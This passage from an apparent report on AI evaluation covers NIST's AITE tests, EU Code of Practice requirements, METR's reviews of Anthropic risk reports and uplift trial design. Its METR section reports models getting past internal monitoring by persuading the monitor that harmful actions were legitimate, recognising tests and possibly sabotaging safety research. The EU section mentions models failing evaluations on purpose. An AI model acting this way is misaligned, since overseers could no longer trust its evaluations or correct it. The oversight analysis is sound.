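| Model and task | Basic prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt | Guidance that protects the task's own rules |
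|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, RAG | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| **Llama, total of 90** | 39 | 44 | 68 | 69 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, RAG | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| **Qwen, total of 90** | 50 | 48 | 65 | 69 |

Generic rules cut Qwen's passes on the RAG task from 26 to 9 but raised its extraction passes from 4 to 22, so its total barely changed. The full "improved" prompt raised Qwen's total by 15 but cut its RAG passes by 10. A team that looked only at the total would have released that prompt, and customers would have received fewer properly cited answers.

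The fall from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to chance. Llama's results on the RAG task changed by only three cases in either direction, which may well be noise. Fifteen of the 30 RAG cases came from templates, so one weakness could produce several similar failures, which makes the published confidence intervals too narrow.

The extraction results mostly reflect how the replies were formatted. Llama scored zero with the basic prompt because the program required the whole reply to be valid JSON, and the models often added an explanation or formatting marks. A program that could find the JSON inside a longer reply would probably have given the basic prompt a much better score. The RAG checks are also crude. They search for citation marks and expected words but don't test whether the cited text supports the answer.

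Commey wrote the prompts, tasks and checks, ran each case once, and used models that were old and small by 2026 standards. The experiment had 30 cases per task, well below the practical minimum of 100 examples suggested in MVES. Its results support a modest conclusion, that teams should test each prompt change on every task that matters to them. The experiment did not test MVES itself, which would require comparing teams that use the suite with teams that don't.

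### NIST's tests on undisclosed data

NIST has run common tests for much longer than it has helped organisations design their own. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* traces this work to fingerprint-recognition systems in the late 1960s and reports hundreds of evaluations since then. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where most NIST documents use "AI".) In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests every model on the same data, with the same measures and scoring.

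NIST (2026) describes two ways to take part. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so developers can't train on the questions. It plans to grow in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests, but will accept very few new tests and models in the first phase.

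NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests at launch. A lower score is better on all three. In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* contained scores for one system, called "Example Model 1".

| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Judge whether an image of measurements shows two dots, one or none | 641 | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Human genome | Decide whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) |
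| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

Example Model 1's genome score of 0.561 is worse than random guessing. The score is an "average error rate", the mean of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. A model that ignores the image and says "yes" to a randomly chosen share *p* of the cases will have a false-alarm rate of *p* and a miss rate of 1 − *p*, so its average error rate is always 0.5.

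The quantum-dot score may be poor too. The model gives a probability for each of the three possibilities, and the score is the mean squared error. If NIST averages the error over the three probabilities, and the correct answer is always a single category, a model that always answers "one third each" gets (4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ÷ 3, or about 0.22, which would also beat the example model. The results page gives no score for such a trivial system, though the Agentic Benchmark Checklist calls for one and NIST could add it with almost no effort.

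The public-safety score gives different weights to false alarms and missed emergencies. Using the same weights for every model allows NIST to rank them, but those weights won't suit every user. A fire service with few staff may worry about false alarms, while a chemical plant may accept dozens of them to avoid missing one leak.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the test data for wrong labels, whereas OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by examining public ones. Only NIST can rerun an AITE test exactly, so everyone else has to rely on NIST's checks.

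### Tailored or comparable

NIST acknowledges the limits of a common test in its *FAQs* on AITE. It warns that nobody should expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks, and explains that test data should reflect the actual application. Much the same reasoning leads to TEVV-Athlon.

But tailored tests make comparisons between organisations unreliable, and buyers and regulators often need those comparisons. A rival insurer might announce that its assistant answers 97% of past questions correctly, against 94% for the insurer in the example. The rival's assistant may be better, but its customers may instead ask easier questions, or its staff may mark more generously. An organisation can still compare its own system before and after a change, which is how MVES works.

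Marks expects auditors, executives and regulators to press for a standard version of TEVV-Athlon, and thinks standardising it would destroy much of its value. In a career spent largely on technology risk assessments, he has learned that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. He would ask four questions before relying on a result: what the organisation wanted to learn, why it chose those measurements, which assumptions or limits affected the results, and what it didn't test.

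His argument works best for an organisation that tests a system for its own use, and so has good reason to find its faults. As he points out, many organisations instead receive evaluation reports from their suppliers. A supplier free to choose any Events can pick ones its product will pass. Marks's question about what the supplier didn't test is then the most useful of the four, but a buyer may not know enough to judge the answer.

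AITE's track for data providers offers a partial solution. The insurer could submit its own unpublished questions and, if NIST accepted the test, learn how several models perform on them under identical conditions. However, the results would be public and would cover only the models. The insurer would still have to test whether its document search works and whether customers understand the answers.

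A group of insurers could also agree on a small common test and design the rest of their assessments separately. With 200 shared questions, they could usually tell an assistant that is right 94% of the time from one that is right 85%, but not from one that is right 92%. They would need to replace the questions regularly, because developers would soon tune their assistants to them.

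## Evaluation requirements in the EU Code of Practice

NIST's guides are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable AI models to evaluate them before selling them in the European Union. Developers must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, though the Act doesn't specify how good a test has to be.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, released in July 2025, gives more detail. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, and developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter has an appendix on evaluations (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

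### Which developers and models it covers

The safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The chairs of the drafting groups expected the chapter to be relevant to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

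Far more companies have signed the Code. In April 2026 the European Commission listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many small firms that probably have no model this large. The news site TechInformed reported that when the first signatories were announced in August 2025, xAI had accepted only the safety chapter, Meta had refused to sign and no Chinese company had joined. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were still not on the Commission's list in September 2026.

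A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. For companies that do sign, the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code.

### What Appendix 3 requires

Under the Code, developers must consider four kinds of risk (ALLAI, 2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have both external validity and internal validity (the result is correct under the test's own conditions). The examples in this table come from a hypothetical test of whether a model can break into office networks.

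| Property | How the test could lack it |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | A software bug ends many attempts early |
| External validity | Real networks have weaknesses that the simulated ones lack |
| Reproducibility | Nobody kept a copy of the simulated networks |

Construct validity isn't on this list, although the Code separately requires methods that suit the model and the risk. The appendix also sets no minimum number of questions or runs. A minimum would be wrong for some tests and might soon be out of date, but without one, two developers can run very different tests and both believe they comply.

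The requirements on elicitation are more specific. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match their set-up to the abilities of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. For example, if criminals could connect the model to hacking tools, testing it in a chat window without such tools isn't enough. Developers must also minimise the risk that the model deceives them during the test, for instance by failing on purpose. The first version of STREAM doesn't cover this risk.

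Developers also need outside evaluators, unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator after a reasonable search (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Evaluators should get adequate access, which could include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator could matter a lot, because few organisations have the skills to do this work.

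### What the AI Office and the public see

Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report contains the evaluation results relevant to the risks and describes how the developer ran and scored each test and elicited the model's abilities, and what resources the evaluators had. Where possible, it compares the scores with those of humans and other versions of the model. STREAM calls for much of the same information in public reports.

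Developers must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore look at some of the evidence directly, but five samples will often miss a fault. If a fault affects a share *f* of the attempts, the chance that it appears at least once among *n* random samples is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ:

| Share of attempts with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 5 samples | In 50 samples |
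|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 92% |

These figures hold only if the reader recognises the fault on sight. The AI Office has the right to ask for more samples, and would need to do so often to find any but the most common faults.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment only at a high level, so it can leave out the number of runs and the prompts. Outsiders can't score the full Model Reports as Reed and colleagues scored public ones, so they have no good way to find out whether the Code has made reporting to the regulator more complete, let alone whether it has improved the tests.

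### The state of enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when it could begin to demand information, require access to a model or order a recall. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

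As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have announced a fine or a recall over the quality of a developer's evaluations. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the Commission may have raised problems privately. Without a public decision, nobody outside the AI Office knows how strictly it interprets phrases such as "internal validity". Developers will probably learn more about this from the first public decision than from the appendix.

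### RAND's four stages

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) more practical advice. The research institute published it two months before the Code, partly for companies that have to meet the Act's evaluation requirements. It collects practices from machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology that may promote the same three properties. Some apply to benchmarks, some to uplift studies and some to many kinds of test.

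The suggestions cover the design, implementation, execution and documentation stages of an evaluation. The table applies these stages to the test of network break-ins. Its steps illustrate what each stage can involve and are not taken from RAND's list.

| Stage | Step | Error it prevents | Property it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Calculate how many networks the test needs | Treating a few failures as proof that the model is harmless | Internal validity |
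| | Copy the software and weaknesses of real offices | Measuring a skill that matters only in the laboratory | External validity |
| Implementation | Have a person break into each network first | Blaming the model for an impossible task | Internal validity |
| | Provide the tools a criminal would use | Underestimating a well-equipped attacker | External validity |
| Execution | Attempt each network several times | Mistaking bad luck for inability | Internal validity |
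| | Read transcripts of the failures | Counting refusals as lack of skill | Internal validity |
| Documentation | Save the networks, code and settings | Leaving others unable to repeat the test | Reproducibility |
| | Record abandoned set-ups | Hiding a set-up in which the model did better | Internal validity |

The first step matters most when a developer wants to rule out a capability. Suppose the model fails to break into any of 20 networks. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still fail on all 20 about one time in twenty, so the test can't exclude rates up to about 14% with 95% confidence. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the highest rate that can't be excluded at that confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3% for 100 networks and 1% for 300.

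Even 3% may be too high, because a criminal who used the model against 50 similar offices would have a 78% chance of getting into at least one. The developer should therefore decide at the design stage what rate would be worrying and build enough networks to detect it. The calculation also assumes that the simulated networks are a fair sample of real ones, and extra runs cannot show whether they are.

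RAND describes its suggestions as preliminary, and nobody seems to have tested whether teams that use them run better evaluations. The Code doesn't require anyone to follow them. They are more useful for planning a defensible test than for proving that a test complies.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Model Reports go mainly to the regulator, so the best public evidence on how a developer's case holds up under outside review comes from reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes under its own safety policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports.

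Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, defined here as a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in some situations is low. It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026.

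Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report, which contains material that the public version leaves out. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusion before publication.

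春夏冬 (2026) describes the findings in detail in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and to Anthropic's training. It also doubted that the methods in the report would reliably have detected a high risk.

It can be reasonable to accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. To see why the distinction matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and an assessment rates 95% of the safe models "low risk".

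| Share of dangerous models that also get "low risk" | Chance that a model with this verdict is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The weaker assessment lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to 6.6%. Its conclusion will still be right for most models, simply because most are safe. METR also thought the risk was low because the models' capabilities were limited, but this reason will weaken as the models improve.

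One of METR's objections was to the benchmark for covert abilities that Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could get around the company's internal monitoring. METR considered the benchmark a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself, because it missed tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. The benchmark lacked construct validity, since a model could do badly on it and still be good at avoiding the monitor. Some of the incidents also fitted a type of misalignment that Anthropic had argued was unlikely, which led METR to doubt the broader argument that such incidents would be rare.

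The unpublished material included examples of earlier troubling behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR judged that the monitoring was weaker than the public report suggested, and that the risk from two ways a model might sabotage safety research was higher. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items. It also recommended an end-to-end test in which people try to defeat the monitoring, which would measure directly what the benchmark only approximated.

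Someone who read only the public report could not have reached the same judgement. An outside reviewer with access to the unpublished material can correct this if the company lets them publish their findings.

### More access and more redactions

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on several different risks in 2026, with different amounts of material:

| Review | Material | METR's conclusion |
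|---|---|---|
| March, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | An unredacted report and other documents | The risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible |
| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report alone | The risk was low, mainly because of limited abilities |
| November, on automated AI research | A private version of the report and extensive unpublished data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

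In the first of these, METR (2026) already suspected that Anthropic's alignment tests were not sensitive enough, partly because the model may have recognised the tests. METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet.

The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out alongside *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR saw far more information for this study than for the October review but could publish less of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers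 move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. Readers therefore learn what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but cannot check much of the reasoning.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that the team has six people and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture are normally excluded. Under these terms, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. It can still require the removal of information in certain agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. METR can, however, state how much access it had.

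These terms are better than those of the October review, though they depend on Anthropic's goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), an essay published in September before Anthropic announced the details, argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

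The October review is some evidence against the charge that METR can't criticise Anthropic, since it was harsh and Anthropic could have blocked it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish an alarming finding but only the company or a government can stop a release. In the EU, the AI Office can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict its sale, and the developer can't opt out.

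### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office's powers. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposed a federal intermediary between AI developers and their evaluators. It notes that carmakers don't certify their own crash tests and public companies can't audit their own accounts, but that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the developer or vendors it has chosen. This is slightly too strong because government institutes also test some models, though developers usually do choose their evaluators.

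They make four recommendations:

1. Create the clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of firms that audit AI.
2. Accredit auditors against clear minimum standards.
3. Fund the system so that new auditors can enter the market, with fees from developers who opt in.
4. Have the clearinghouse assign auditors to developers.

The fourth would probably increase independence the most. Suppose each of five accredited auditors has a 30% chance of approving a particular flawed evaluation. A developer who can approach them one after another without disclosing refusals has an 83% chance of finding one that approves it. If the clearinghouse picks the auditor, the chance stays at 30%. An auditor that doesn't depend on the developer for its next contract also has less reason to be lenient.

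Anthropic itself recognises that funding is a problem. 春夏冬 reports that the company pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for evaluation work, but thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled source or the government. The proposed fees would be such a source, but they are optional, so a developer with something to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers began to insist on an audit by the clearinghouse.

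Accreditation is the most debatable of the four recommendations, because an accreditor needs to know what competent work looks like. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, and crash-test laboratories can repeat the same collision with every car, but AI evaluators don't yet agree on comparable methods, or even on how flexible a report template should be. If an accreditor had made Anthropic's benchmark for covert abilities a minimum standard in July, auditors would have had to keep running it after METR explained why it was inadequate. Developers could also have trained their models to pass it.

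Strict requirements might also exclude small specialists. A large consulting firm can afford a department for accreditation paperwork, but a nonprofit of 35 people may have to take researchers away from testing to do it. That would be a bad outcome if the nonprofit understands the models better than the firm does.

Waiting also has a drawback, since methods may keep changing for as long as the models do, and in the meantime any firm can call itself an AI auditor. A sensible compromise would be to begin with requirements that don't depend on a particular test. These could require auditors to disclose their funding and personal ties, protect confidential data, show relevant expertise and publish what access they had. The clearinghouse could issue separate guidance on methods and revise it every few months.

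Such a certificate would show buyers that an auditor was qualified and had no obvious conflict of interest, but not that a particular evaluation was sound, so auditors would still have to publish enough detail for others to judge the work. A pool of accredited auditors could also help the AI Office. Developers in the EU may skip an outside evaluation if they can't find a qualified evaluator, and a public list of available evaluators would make that excuse much harder to accept.

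## Guidelines for randomised trials of AI assistance

Many safety decisions depend on what people can do with a model, which benchmark scores predict poorly. By mid-2025, leading models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory biology, which raised the fear that they could teach beginners to make viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 77 beginners had access to those models and the internet, and 76 others had the internet alone. Both groups spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed the core tasks.

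Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the information a model needs, while a beginner has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes how to measure this gap by comparing experts, beginners without AI, beginners with AI, and the models alone on the same questions.

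### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers assign each participant at random to work with the AI system or with ordinary tools, then score everyone's work the same way. If people chose for themselves, the more skilled or motivated ones might choose AI, and their results would make the AI look more helpful than it is. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups if the groups are large enough.

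Suppose 200 trainee electricians each have to find a fault in a control panel. With AI, 50 of 100 find it, and without AI, 25 of 100 do. Now suppose 20 weak trainees in the comparison group secretly use AI on their phones. Only one of them would have found the fault alone, but six find it with AI.

| | With AI | Comparison group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 25 points | 2.0 |
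| Twenty people cheat | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 points | 1.7 |
| Researchers exclude the cheats | 50 of 100 | 24 of 80 | 20 points | 1.7 |

It's better to keep all trainees in the group they were assigned to and divide the difference between the groups' results by the difference in their use of AI. If everyone in the AI group used it and 20% of the comparison group cheated by using it too, a 20-point difference becomes 20 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 25 points, which is the true effect. Excluding the trainees who cheated doesn't help, because it removes weak trainees from the comparison group but not from the AI group. The correction requires knowing how many trainees cheated, and it assumes that AI helped them as much as it would help anyone else.

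Such errors matter when a decision depends on the ratio. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trials with biology experts gave a ratio of 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 the company had set in advance. For the electricians, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 2.0 runs from about 1.4 to 3.0 even if nobody cheats. A trial of that size is too small to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and a few cheats could push the result below the threshold.

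Ratios from different trials are also hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives 1.82 for Claude Opus 4, while a table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives 2.53, apparently from a different trial. The kind of task also affects the result. The same table includes a study in which AI made 57 beginners about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks, a far larger effect than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

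### What practitioners find difficult

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one in mid-2025. The interviews covered 16 studies in fields such as biology, cybersecurity and medicine, with a median of 110 participants. The researchers behind three of the studies didn't expect to publish them, so the interviews contain experience that isn't available elsewhere. However, 14 of the 16 interviewees worked at US institutions and only one worked for an AI company.

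The interviewees described nine problems. The table pairs each with one of the remedies they suggested.

| Stage | Problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A study can test only a few of the ways to reach a goal | Shared libraries of tasks |
| | Ordinary tools already contain AI, so it's unclear what the comparison group should have | Agreed comparison groups for common settings |
| Recruitment | Attackers won't volunteer, and professionals are expensive | Use the staggered launch of a product as an experiment |
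| | Some participants are much better at using AI than others | Measure their skill, train everyone, or balance the groups |
| Running the study | The model changes partway through | Fixed versions that developers keep available |
| | The comparison group uses AI or picks up tips from people who have it | Separate the groups, block websites and check logs |
| | Participants know they have AI, and their expectations affect their work | Hide each person's group from whoever scores the work |
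| Documentation | Companies or security concerns keep details secret | Advisory boards, and fuller reports for trusted readers |
| | The results cover one model at one time | Standard tasks and comparison groups |

Paskov and colleagues consider models that change during a study the problem most specific to language models. One interviewee noticed that a model had begun to refuse many more requests, although its name hadn't changed. If every participant receives an update at the same time, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing product. If some receive it earlier than others, people in the same group are no longer getting the same treatment.

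The tools a comparison group normally uses also change over time. A 2021 study of programmers could reasonably have given its comparison group a code editor with simple autocomplete, but many editors now include a language model. Suppose researchers always give the comparison group whatever is normal that year, and each of four new models raises the success rate by 10 points over the last. Every study will report an uplift of 10 points, even though the success rate is now 40 points higher than it was without any of the models. Researchers can avoid this by keeping a second comparison group with no AI, though this requires more participants.

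Differences in skill at using AI make it hard to say how long a result will hold. One interviewee expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of practice. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it will help people who have had years to learn to use it, but most studies measure how much it helps people now. Training the participants narrows this gap, though an afternoon of training probably doesn't narrow it much.

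Some of the remedies conflict. Paying participants for success makes them behave more like determined attackers but gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. A staggered launch lets researchers study ordinary customers but not criminals. Using a fixed model version depends on the developer, who may not want to keep an old model running for an outside team.

### The May 2026 guidelines

Christopher Kelly, Angelica Chowdhury and colleagues wrote *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* partly in response to these problems. They intend it as a planning aid for researchers, a scoring guide for reviewers and a basis for later standards.

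Kelly and colleagues start from four kinds of validity that are standard in social science: construct, external, internal and statistical conclusion validity. In a trial, internal validity means that AI, and not something else, caused the difference between the groups. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the numbers are strong enough to support the claim. Kelly and colleagues add a fifth principle, that other people should be able to see what the researchers did, check it and repeat it.

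Their 33 guidelines are in a single numbered list, which divides roughly into five groups:

| Group | Guidelines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 6 | Register the plan in advance; choose one main outcome; test the measures in a pilot |
| Participants | 6 | Define the population; measure skill with AI before random assignment |
| Running the trial | 8 | Log who uses AI; give both groups the same interface apart from the AI |
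| Statistics | 6 | Calculate the sample size; report the size of the effect with its uncertainty |
| Reporting | 7 | Report harms such as loss of skill; disclose free access from an AI company |

If the electricians with AI also get a well-designed app that displays the wiring diagram, the trial measures the combined effect of the app and the AI, which is easy to overlook. In their guideline on interfaces, Kelly and colleagues recommend giving the comparison group the same app with the AI switched off.

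The guidelines also set four levels of transparency:

1. **Disclosure.** The authors state whether they followed each open-science practice, and how.
2. **Sharing.** They put the data, code and materials where others can use them.
3. **Verification.** An independent party confirms that the shared material is complete, that the code produces the published results and that the registration came before the data.
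4. **Repeatability.** Other researchers rerun the same analysis, try other reasonable analyses of the same data, or repeat the trial with new participants.

Kelly and colleagues want authors to make strong claims only if their study has reached the higher levels. The fourth level has three separate kinds of check because a study can pass one and fail another. Kelly and colleagues cite social science research in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original numbers.

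In their most demanding statistical guideline, Kelly and colleagues want new claims about AI's effects to have a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if AI had no effect. They also suggest planning trials around an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, a trial needs about 130 people per group at the usual threshold and about 220 at the stricter one. Half of the studies in the interviews had 110 participants or fewer in total.

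The stricter threshold suits a company's claim that its product makes workers more productive, because a false positive would mislead customers. When the question is whether a model helps people make weapons, missing a real effect is worse than a false positive, and a stricter threshold makes a miss more likely. Kelly and colleagues also recommend reporting exact p-values and confidence intervals, which helps because a safety team can then see the largest effect consistent with the data. The guidelines would be better if they set a separate standard for tests of danger.

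Romero-Severson and colleagues go much further in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). After trying out a laboratory protocol with volunteers, they concluded that statistical tests make no sense for uplift studies. They prefer a detailed description of how AI changes people's behaviour, partly because regulators don't yet use these studies for yes-or-no decisions. But a developer with a threshold of 2 is making such a decision, and a description can't show whether the AI group did better by chance. Their approach seems most useful for small pilots, which can reveal why people fail but have too few participants to measure the effect.

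Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether following their guidelines improves research, and that small teams may struggle to afford it.

### What carries over from medicine

CONSORT is a checklist for the report of a medical trial, and SPIRIT is a checklist for the protocol, the plan that researchers write before the trial starts. Readers can compare the report with the protocol to check whether the researchers changed the main outcome after seeing the results. Preregistration, in which researchers put a dated plan in a public registry, serves the same purpose, and Kelly and colleagues recommend it for every trial of AI assistance.

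Much of the medical material needs no change. Authors still have to explain how they assigned people at random, how they concealed the next assignment from the staff who enrolled participants, how they chose the sample size, and how many people dropped out of each group. They should also report harms and funding.

Other items need adapting:

| Subject | Drug trial | Trial of AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
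| Blinding | Patients often don't know whether they have the drug | Participants know they have AI, but the people who score the work need not |
| Treatment | The drug stays the same | Authors list model versions, dates of updates and active safeguards |
| Comparison group | It rarely has access to the drug | Authors describe its tools and how they detected forbidden use of AI |
| Openness | Researchers can usually publish the full protocol | Some tasks may be too dangerous to describe |

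The AI versions of the medical checklists already cover part of this. CONSORT-AI requires the algorithm's version, and SPIRIT-AI requires a plan for handling updates to it. Kelly and colleagues slightly overstate the gap when they write that existing frameworks largely omit how people interact with AI, because they also credit CONSORT-AI with covering it. The main additions are participants' skill with AI, the spread of AI into the comparison group, and a review of which details are safe to publish.

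A trial of dangerous skills can also cause an unusual kind of harm, because a participant who succeeds may have learned something dangerous. Hong and colleagues dealt with this by using harmless materials and unconnected tasks, so nobody carried out the whole process.

### A trial that followed CONSORT

Hong and colleagues state that their trial meets CONSORT 2025 requirements. They registered the trial before it began and a detailed analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. An independent statistician made the random assignments. Only the two coordinators who collected the samples knew which group each participant was in, and they did not score the work. Everyone received four hours of AI training before being assigned to a group, so the training itself didn't give the AI group an advantage.

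The researchers disclosed several changes they made during the study. For the virus-production task, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They did this after the laboratory work had ended but before they knew the results for each group, so those results could not have influenced the change. The participants with AI also received GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore measured access to the models three leading companies offered that summer, and it can't show how much any one model helped.

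Cheating doesn't seem to have been a serious problem. The researchers blocked AI tools on the devices they supplied, and only 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group reported using AI to help with the study, in at most a quarter of sessions. Even if those four had used it constantly, the measured difference would have shrunk by only about 5%. More people may have cheated without admitting it.

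The trial's weakness was its sample size. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the comparison group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of all participants did. At such low rates, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its result is weak evidence that AI made no difference. In an unplanned analysis of all five tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

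People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. That count overstates the evidence, because the steps come in sequence and anyone who reaches the fifth has also completed the first four. The result still suggests that AI helped people get started, which the main outcome could not show.

The cell-culture task shows why it matters which participants are analysed. Among everyone assigned to a group, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, the figures were 80% and 63% (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues are right to treat the first result as the main analysis, because the second, although it looks more convincing, excludes people after random assignment, as in the electricians example. Neither result would meet the 0.005 threshold.

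The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues disclose this and report that the funders had no authority over the design. Hong also co-wrote the interview study and knew the common problems unusually well, so other teams may not run a trial this carefully.

No published trial seems to have reported following the May 2026 guidelines, but a large trial can easily take more than a few months to plan, run and publish.

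### NIST's draft on uplift

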